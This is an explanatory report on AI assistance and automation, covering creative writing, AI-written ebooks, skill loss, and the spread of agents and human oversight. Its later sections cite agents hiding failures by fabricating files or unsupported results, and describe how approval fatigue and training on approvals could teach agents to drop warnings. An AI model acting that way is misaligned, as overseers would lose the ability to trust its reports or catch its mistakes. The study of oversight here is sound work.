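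Two experiments from 2025 also suggest that AI assistance doesn't inevitably make creative work more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment using story plots from ten different AI personas, and concluded that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same AI in the same way. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed groups over repeated rounds of story-writing. AI-only groups started with the most varied stories but lost variety over time, and groups that mixed people and AI ended with the most varied stories.

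### Three times as many books

Amazon gained about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month until late 2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran previews of a sample of books through an AI detector. They found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023, about 30 per cent by the end of 2023, and over 60 per cent during 2025.

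The average book got worse, at least by Reimers and Waldfogel's measure, which is the number of reader ratings it receives. Compared with other books from the same category and month, those with AI text attracted about 61 per cent fewer ratings. Most of this gap exists because less successful and less experienced authors are more likely to use AI. When the researchers compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained, and that remainder was shrinking.

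A lower average doesn't necessarily hurt readers, who can ignore bad books. If 2,000 extra books include 50 that people enjoy, readers are better off. This is roughly what happened. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no better than before, but lower-ranked books were. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised the total benefit to readers by about 7 per cent in 2025, which is small given the enormous increase in the number of books. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, a retitled version of the paper, describes the gain only as modest in its abstract.

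The study is also fairly reassuring for established authors. Those who were publishing before 2023 have released more books since, and the number and popularity of books without AI text have stayed about the same.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to daily sales. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of these books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while their revenue grew only ninefold. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts with almost nothing, which exaggerates both multiples.

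A fairer comparison uses each book's revenue up to 90 days after release. Among books that had no AI text and sold at least one copy, average revenue fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025. It rose by 35 per cent in the eighth, a combination of fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI books appeared last and were least common. This is consistent with AI books taking money from other authors, but the genres differ in many other ways. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, which this explanation doesn't predict.

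Both studies can be right. Suppose an author used to publish one novel a year that earned $5,000, and now publishes two that earn $3,000 each. Revenue per book has fallen by 40 per cent, but the author earns $1,000 more a year for twice as many books. Neither study tracks authors' total income, so they don't show whether this is common.

They are also better evidence about automation than about assistance. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, only about 5 per cent of previews mixed human and AI text. A novelist who asks AI for plot ideas or criticism and then writes every sentence would count as not using it. The closest thing to evidence on assistance is a group of novels in which Chakrabarty and colleagues detected AI in some of the text, but no more than a quarter of it. These made up 17 per cent of the books and 16 per cent of sales, so they sold about as well as the average book. Novels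 with more AI text made up 20 per cent of the books but only 12 per cent of sales.

### Who is the author?

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office said that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined "sufficient expressive elements". As Reimers and Waldfogel quote it, a person can meet this standard if their own work is perceptible in the output or if they creatively arrange or modify it, but not through "the mere provision of prompts".

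A novelist who accepts a few suggested words while writing a chapter should have little trouble getting copyright under this rule. If a model polishes the novelist's draft, the parts that still show the novelist's own writing can qualify. But if the novelist types "write a sad chapter set in a lighthouse" and publishes the result unchanged, other people may be free to copy it.

In March 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute when they work with AI.

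That question matters for the most promising arrangement in Li and colleagues' experiment, in which a person plans the story and AI writes it. Copyright protects how someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so the planner might own the wording of the plan but very little of the finished story. A person who rewrites the AI's text has a stronger claim, though readers found those stories less creative.

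Courts also have to decide whether copyright law allows AI companies to train models on books without permission. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria suggested that such cases might depend on whether AI books flood the market and reduce sales of human ones, but said the plaintiffs had not provided evidence of this. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their findings partly as a response to that lack of evidence.

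### What writers want

Authors are split on whether to use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, mostly self-published, in which 45 per cent were using AI to assist with their work, 48 per cent neither used it nor planned to, and 7 per cent thought they might. In a different survey that November, 61 per cent of writers said they used AI tools, but only 42 per cent of fiction authors did.

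More than three-quarters of the authors who didn't use AI in the April survey considered it unethical, and this group made up over a third of all respondents. The question was about AI as an assistant, so these authors reject augmentation as well as automation. Designers could address complaints about clumsy controls or bland suggestions with a better interface, but not the objection that a model's makers trained it on other people's novels.

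Other writers are more concerned with automation. In June 2025, 70 authors, including Colleen Hoover and Dennis Lehane, published an open letter asking publishers to pledge never to release books created by machines. By April 2026, it had 448 signatures from authors and other people in publishing. The letter also asks publishers not to replace their staff with AI tools or "degrade their positions into AI monitors", which is close to the job people are left with when they check an agent's work.

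## Do people keep their skills when AI assists them?

People who let AI do an unfamiliar task tend to learn less about how to do it. It is much less certain that experienced people lose skills they already have.

A tool can improve what someone produces now but later leave them less able to work without it. This worry is old in aviation. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues point out in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* that the American aviation regulator has advised pilots to minimise their use of autopilot so that they can still fly safely when it fails. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

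Lost skill can also make a tool look more helpful than it is. Suppose a programmer scores 60 on a test without AI and 70 with it, a gain of 10 points. A year later, the programmer scores 50 without AI and still 70 with it. The measured gain has doubled to 20 points, although the programmer's work with AI is no better.

AI could leave people unable to find a bug either by keeping trainees from learning how or by causing experts to forget, and researchers need different experiments to detect the two problems. They can test the effect on learning by teaching something new to two groups, one with AI and one without, and testing everyone without AI an hour later. To find out whether experts lose skills, they have to follow them for months or years, while many other things change.

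### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could get help from a chatbot, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

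In two pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin found that about 25 to 35 per cent of the control group used AI when they were supposed to work without it, so the researchers switched to a recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings.

In the main experiment, the AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the quiz, they scored roughly 50 per cent, against 65 per cent for the control group, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, but 4.15 ÷ 27 is about 15 per cent.) The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors), perhaps because the control group had more practice at it. The median programmer in the control group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

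Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
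| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people who used the AI to understand Trio averaged about 69 per cent, at least as well as the control group. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over all the work, which seems little extra time for learning so much more.

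But these groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the AI. Curious programmers might both ask more questions and do better on quizzes. Anthropic says in its summary of the experiment that the analysis doesn't show that asking questions caused the better scores. Participants who retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it did not score notably differently, so any benefit probably comes from thinking about the code rather than spending longer on it.

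The control group did better at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had coded for at least seven years. But less experienced programmers, who gained the most from Copilot in the company trials, also have the most left to learn.

The study covered only an hour with a new library, so its results may not hold over a career. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and none of them needed Trio for their job. Someone who used it every day would have more chances to learn, with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin didn't test coding agents, but they expect agents to reduce learning further because using them takes even less effort.

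### A chatbot that gives hints

Bastani and colleagues ran their experiment in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and others had a tutor that used the same model, GPT-4, with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

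The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of the classes without one, out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no measurable difference to exam scores.

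Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only about half the time, so another possible explanation is that it taught them the wrong methods. But its errors of reasoning, which greatly reduced practice scores, had no clear effect on the exam.

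Assistance doesn't have to reduce learning, since the same model reduced it in one design but not in the other. The title of the 2025 journal version, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, emphasizes the role of design. The comparison doesn't show that hints alone made the difference, because the tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

The tutor also didn't teach students more than their books did. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought it a huge success. Students who used the tutor believed it had improved their exam results, and those with the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had done worse. The programmers in METR's first trial also overestimated how much AI had helped them.

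Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but not in the exam. Many trials have found that AI helps less skilled people most. If those people don't learn from the help, they will be just as far behind when they have to work without it.

### Do experienced doctors get worse?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction.

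| Period | AI | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). In the later months, detection was 22.4 per cent without AI and 25.3 per cent with it, but the doctors had done at least as well without AI a few months earlier, so the difference doesn't show that AI improved on their earlier performance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline could explain part of the benefit of AI in randomized trials, where the doctors in the unaided examinations may also have grown used to AI.

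The study shows that detection fell after the AI arrived, but not that the AI caused the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But in January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

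The detection rate with AI, 25.3 per cent, adds to the doubt. If the AI helped and the patients were similar, one might expect that rate to be higher than the earlier 28.4 per cent. A change in patients would explain why both later rates were lower, but so would doctors paying less attention, whether the AI was on or off. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and treats this study as an early signal.

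Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors had more likely got used to the AI pointing things out and were looking less carefully. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After the researchers adjusted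 for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance had clearly changed. The less experienced doctors showed no measurable loss of skill, but they also didn't show the lasting improvement that Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to gain from using AI.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If the problem is inattention, it might disappear soon after doctors stop using AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest something similar. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it. The trial also doesn't rule out a real loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points.

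Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection didn't decline. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Measuring what people can still do

Most trials of AI tools can't detect lost skill because they only measure what people produce with the tool. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose tracking joint output and unaided ability together. They speak of *amplification* when there is human-AI synergy and the person's own ability doesn't decline. They speak of *delegation* when the person hands over more and more of the reasoning and gets worse at doing it alone. Two of their measures are:

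*collaborative gain = (joint score − better score of the two alone) ÷ better score of the two alone*

*drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests*

In their example, an engineer working alone diagnoses 70 per cent of faults correctly, an AI diagnoses 80 per cent, and the two together diagnose 92 per cent. The collaborative gain is (92 − 80) ÷ 80, or 15 per cent, so there is human-AI synergy. If the engineer takes another test without AI ten months later and scores 60, the drift is −1 point a month. The joint score might still be 92, in which case nobody would notice the decline without the second test.

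Di Santi and Florida also define a dependency ratio, the AI's score divided by the joint score. Here it is 80 ÷ 92, or 0.87, and they class anything from 0.8 to 1 as dominated by the AI. This ratio seems less useful because, when the AI is the stronger partner, it only restates the collaborative gain and doesn't measure who did the work. If an AI scores 90 out of 100 alone, the ratio can't fall below 0.9, however much the person contributes.

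The results so far come from a simulation, not from people. Di Santi and Florida assumed that simulated workers learn almost 50 times more slowly when they use AI, and that their skills fade as they rely on it. As expected from these assumptions, workers who always used AI ended up with hardly any skill.

Measured drift was close to zero for every pattern of AI use, including total reliance. Di Santi and Florida measured drift near the end of each run, when the workers' skills had probably already stopped falling. A company could make the same mistake if it first tested its staff after years of AI use. It would find no drift and might conclude that they had lost no skill.

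A useful test of whether people keep their skills needs to measure those skills before they start using AI. It also needs a comparison group that works without AI, because people's skills change with experience anyway. Finally, it needs some unfamiliar problems, because people can stay good at routine work while losing the ability to handle surprises. The comparison group may be the hardest part to arrange, as METR found when many programmers refused to work without AI.

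### Which skills are worth losing?

A decline in unaided ability isn't always worth preventing. Someone who has used a calculator for years may be slow at long division, but calculators are cheap, reliable and nearly always within reach, so the loss hardly matters. They can spend the time they save on more interesting mathematics.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports a similar argument from the surgeon Nabil Chehade. Chehade used to worry that younger surgeons, trained in keyhole and robotic methods, wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, "they don't need to open the belly", because newer technology can deal with many of those complications.

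This is a good reply to anyone who wants to preserve every skill, but it depends on the technology being reliable. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, whereas the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish classrooms was wrong about half the time. In Chehade's story, there was also presumably a period when some complications still needed open surgery but fewer surgeons were good at it.

A reasonable criterion is to keep a skill if people need it to notice when the AI is wrong, or to take over when it fails and there is no time to relearn. Rough estimation meets this criterion, unlike long division, because it can reveal that someone typed an extra zero. Spotting adenomas also meets it, because the software gives no warning about a growth it has missed.

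Shen and Tamkin argue that programmers who oversee AI need to debug, read code and understand concepts, while remembering exact syntax will matter less, so their quiz tested those three skills and left out code-writing. The AI group therefore did worse on the skills that programmers most need to keep, especially if their job is to approve an agent's changes.

The criterion is harder to apply if people learn to judge work by doing it. The programmers who worked without AI probably got better at debugging because they had to fix their own mistakes. If so, beginners may still need to write a lot of code by hand, even if they will never do so in their jobs.

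The skills worth keeping also change as checking improves. For many of OpenAI's mathematical results, a computer can verify every step of the proof, so nobody has to be good at finding mistakes there. Someone still has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove.

Some people will want to keep a skill for other reasons. A novelist who loves writing dialogue has good reason to keep doing it, however reliable the AI becomes.

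## Why do AI companies move from assistants to agents, and who objects?

AI companies are moving to agents mainly because an agent can finish a job while its user does something else, and a company that sells only suggestions could lose customers to one that sells finished work. Safety researchers object that people can't supervise agents properly, some workers fear for their jobs, and some economists think companies have too much incentive to automate.

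### From suggestions to ongoing responsibilities

The products changed in fairly small steps:

| Product | Date | What the software does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | June 2022 | Suggests the next piece of code | Accepts or ignores each suggestion |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Answers a message | Decides what to do with the answer |
| Claude Code | May 2025 | Edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task | Sets the task, steers and reviews |
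| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Operates a web browser, files and spreadsheets | Sets the task and supervises |
| ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | Does long jobs across apps and files | Decides what it can access and when it must check in |
| Dots | September 2026 | Monitors the user's apps, and suggests or completes next steps | Assigns responsibilities and approves sensitive actions |

The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent could shop, find restaurant reservations and list candidates for a job, and that OpenAI acknowledged this brought more risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes a version for teams that keeps a memory of earlier work and can request approvals. Administrators decide which tools it may use.

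Each Dot, a personal agent from OpenAI, has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). It keeps working after the user closes the chat. OpenAI first offered Dots only on its more expensive plans, then added the $20-a-month plan in December, citing improved efficiency (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). CNA reports that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half (October 2026, "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy").

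These personal agents also take over some of the goal-setting. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is much like Engelbart's imaginary "clerk", which pointed out problems and left the decisions to the architect. In another of OpenAI's examples, the Dot helps build a website for the user's new business and then keeps looking for customers as the business grows. That goal has no natural end, and the Dot has to choose most of the smaller goals itself.

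### Why sell agents?

OpenAI's head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, said the company wants to build "your own personal agent" for everything in the user's life, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. Such an agent becomes more useful, and probably harder to leave, as the user connects more accounts to it, so companies have a reason to offer one before their competitors do.

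Agents also use much more computing. In its June report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) measures this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among work conversations, those that produce an app use over three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. One app therefore needs as much computing as at least 15 explanations. The extra use benefits a company that charges by the token, as Anthropic does when developers build its models into their own software. It is less attractive under a flat monthly subscription, which may be why OpenAI waited for Dots to become more efficient before offering them to more people.

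AI companies also use agents in their own work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools. But as with the GitHub figures, people might have adopted a tool just when they had more to do.

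### Are people delegating more?

Anthropic has published the longest public record of whether people use AI to help with their work or to do it for them. The first report in its Economic Index, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), covers conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. Claude matched each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 tasks in an American government database of occupations and labelled how the person and the AI worked together.

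Anthropic's September 2025 report explains the five labels:

- *Directive*: the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- *Feedback loop*: the user hands over a task and gives Claude feedback as needed.
- *Learning*: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- *Task iteration*: the user and Claude develop the work together.
- *Validation*: the user asks for feedback on their own work.

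Anthropic counts the first two as automation and the other three as augmentation. This is a loose standard for augmentation, since in task iteration Claude might write every sentence while the user asks for changes. Task iteration is also hard to distinguish from a feedback loop. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual.

The table shows the results for Claude.ai, the chat website, from Anthropic (2026)'s January report.

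| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

(Handa and colleagues originally gave the first pair as 57 and 43 per cent.) Anthropic's March 2026 report says augmentation then increased slightly, and PPC Land puts its share at 53 per cent for February 2026. The latest report, from June 2026, compares users by their share of automated conversations but gives no new overall split in its main text.

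On these figures, chat users delegated only slightly more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The ups and downs in between are hard to interpret, partly because they depend on which model labels the conversations. When Anthropic had an older Claude model label the August conversations, the automation share was 45 per cent instead of 49, a difference as large as the fall between August and November.

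The figures also leave out a lot of the growth in agents. Since August 2025, programming work has moved from the chat website to Anthropic's service for developers, where Claude Code accounts for much of the use. Anthropic found in August 2025 that 77 per cent of use through the developer service was automated. If people take their most automated jobs there, the conversations left on the chat website will look more collaborative even if nobody has changed how they work.

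### Conversations, tasks and hours

Automation's share of conversations can differ from its share of the work. Suppose an editor has ten conversations with Claude in a day. Nine are questions about a word or a fact, and each saves 2 minutes. In the tenth, Claude writes a whole newsletter, which saves 3 hours. Augmentation makes up 90 per cent of the conversations, but automation accounts for 180 of the 198 minutes saved, or 91 per cent.

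Agents can distort the count in the other direction. Claude Code breaks a programming job into many small requests to the model, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task, so one afternoon's job can count dozens of times. Anthropic's March report showed a sharp fall in automation on the developer service, but this might partly reflect how Claude Code divides its work rather than any change in what people delegate.

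Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used Anthropic's data on 3,364 tasks and concluded that 78.7 per cent of interactions were augmentation. But they counted feedback loops, which made up 32.5 per cent of interactions, as augmentation. If we count these as automation, as Anthropic does, augmentation falls to 46.2 per cent and automation rises to 53.8 per cent. The same data can therefore support the claim that AI mostly helps people or the claim that it mostly replaces their effort.

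The June report makes a better comparison because it looks at how people make the same thing with different products. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. The chats include some sessions with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude has on average 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in the chats. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks.

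Even among sessions that use Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, Claude has 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat, so Claude Code users' choice of more capable models doesn't fully explain the gap. This supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The product may not cause the whole difference, though, because people who prefer to delegate may be more likely to choose Claude Code.

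People who delegate a task to AI may still take part in it. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute ("Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", Decrypt, October 2026). At most about 12 per cent of changes were therefore fully autonomous. But "steer or contribute" could cover anything from one correction to a day of close collaboration. Many of these changes might count as automation in Anthropic's index, which can class a task as automated even if the user gives feedback.

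### What do users think?

Anthropic also surveyed its users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how they used Claude. People who delegated more were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work over the next year, and more likely to say AI had made their skills more valuable. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more, though the result barely changed when Anthropic allowed for how long people had been using Claude.

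Early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs. Only 10 per cent of all respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 per cent chance of losing theirs. These fears have some basis at Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of technical hiring.

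When asked what they hoped for in ten years, over half of the respondents mentioned collaborating with AI on meaningful work or keeping a career that matters. Just over half also hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs, so many people evidently want both. However, the respondents were frequent Claude users, which leaves out people who avoid AI because they object to it, and only 12 per cent were women.

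People who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to delegate a task with a single instruction, according to PPC Land. They also succeeded more often, by about 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for differences in tasks, models and countries. But Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, and people who had poor results may have quit before six months.

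### The dispute over tools that advise

Researchers argued about whether AI should advise or act long before today's AI assistants and agents existed. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Among other objections, he argued that the group had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI.

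Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It calculates a good route and displays it, and a driver who dislikes the route can ignore it. He thought a far more intelligent program could work the same way, in two steps:

1. The program calculates which action would do best by some measure, given the available data.
2. It reports that action to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

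An agent would carry out the action at step 2 instead of reporting it. Karnofsky thought advisory software was the normal kind, and a powerful tool could help people who wanted a safe agent work out how to build one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that Google Maps is safe largely because its problem is narrow. Everyone understands what a shorter route is, and a driver can see most of what matters on the map. A plan to change something complicated has far too many effects for anyone to review. The program has to select which ones to report, and selecting well requires information about what people care about.

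Suppose a program recommends a pesticide that would double a region's harvest but kill the fish in its rivers within ten years. If the program's summary leaves out the fish, the farmers will approve the plan and carry it out, with the same result as if the program had acted on its own. Knowing what to include in the summary requires much the same understanding of human values as building a safe agent, so designing the program as a tool doesn't avoid the hardest part of the problem.

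In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose to agents even if the tools were safer. Part of the argument is economic. Suppose a job has 200 steps that each take a computer one second. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the job takes about 103 minutes. An agent that does all 200 steps and then waits for a ten-minute review takes about 13 minutes. A person who approves nearly everything a tool recommends would also be tempted to let it act without approval.

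By 2018, DeepMind had moved from an assistant to an agent for cooling Google's data centres. Its AI originally gave recommendations to human operators, who found that carrying them out took too much effort. DeepMind then let the AI control the cooling directly, within safety limits that the operators set (*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools that only answer questions. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and it learns from the results, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it.

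### Whose predictions held up?

Gwern's commercial prediction has held up best. OpenAI went from a chatbot to an agent that acts on its own initiative in less than four years, and its competitors made similar moves. The prediction about learning also looks good, since companies now train models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks such as fixing software.

But agents haven't replaced tools. About half of the conversations on Claude.ai were still collaborative in early 2026, and people still contributed to most code changes at DeepMind. The 13-minute example holds only if a short review at the end is enough. If a person needs an hour to understand what the agent did, most of the advantage disappears.

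Karnofsky was right that useful advisory AI would come first. For several years, the most capable general-purpose systems did little but answer questions. He was also right that people would use such systems to help build later ones, though they have used them to make agents more capable as well as safer. But the advisory period was short and did little to stop companies from building agents. A language model that writes good instructions for a person can usually write them for a computer too, so developers needed little more than a loop and some tools to turn one into an agent.

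Yudkowsky's objection has held up only in part. Language models are much better at predicting what people care about than his argument might suggest. A current model asked about the pesticide would very likely mention the fish. But a model that can identify what matters doesn't always report it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed their failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results, and evidence that the reasoning a model displays may not be what drove its actions. A person who relies on the agent's summary would miss these problems.

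### The case for keeping people in charge

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, have made the safety case in two papers. The first, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), written with two colleagues, argues that the risks to people grow as they give up more control to a system. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the output determines which path the program takes, which tools it uses and whether it continues. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code without limits that people set in advance.

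This argument holds even if AI has no bad intentions. When a model that can only write text makes something up, it will mislead a reader. If it can also send email, the same error might reach a thousand customers, and if it can move money, the error might empty an account. The paper therefore recommends systems that leave people some control, and it doesn't object to all agents.

One of the paper's examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations before staff compared different warning systems and found the mistake. This is a good argument for human judgement, but the staff had a second source of information. If they had only been able to look at the faulty display and press "approve", they might not have caught the mistake.

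That problem is the subject of Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 paper. They argue that human oversight as companies now arrange it tends to destroy itself:

1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them.
2. It repeatedly asks for permission, and the user stops paying attention to the requests. They call this "approval fatigue".
3. With less practice at the underlying work, the user becomes worse at noticing mistakes.
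4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent learns to produce whatever tired people approve.

Suppose tired users approve 95 per cent of short, confident plans but only 80 per cent of plans that explain their risks. Training on those approvals would favour the first kind, and later users would see fewer warnings, even if nobody at the company intended this.

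The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Step 3 is less certain, at least for experienced people. Mitchell and colleagues present step 4 as a potential risk rather than something they have observed.

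### Can better design fix approval?

If users approve most requests without reading them, asking for approval more often could make an agent less safe. Suppose a personal agent asks its user to approve 60 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and the user reads ten requests carefully and accepts the rest. The user has a one in six chance of catching the harmful action. If the agent asked only about the 12 riskiest actions, and the harmful one was among them, a user who still read ten would have a five in six chance. This only works if the agent or its developers know which actions are risky.

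Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar, along with many other measures. Users could review related changes as a batch, or write down their own decision before seeing the agent's. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks, have people practise without AI, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work.

The most useful suggestion from Mitchell and colleagues is probably to plant known errors in the agent's work to test whether oversight is effective. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60 per cent. If the agent also makes 50 real mistakes that are about equally hard to spot, the reviewer will miss roughly 20 of them. The number of approvals alone is not enough to estimate how many mistakes get through. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the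 results to judge staff.

They also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that evaluating a search result is much easier than following a long plan while the agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This seems right about how much attention agents require, but people may still learn which kinds of work they can safely leave unsupervised.

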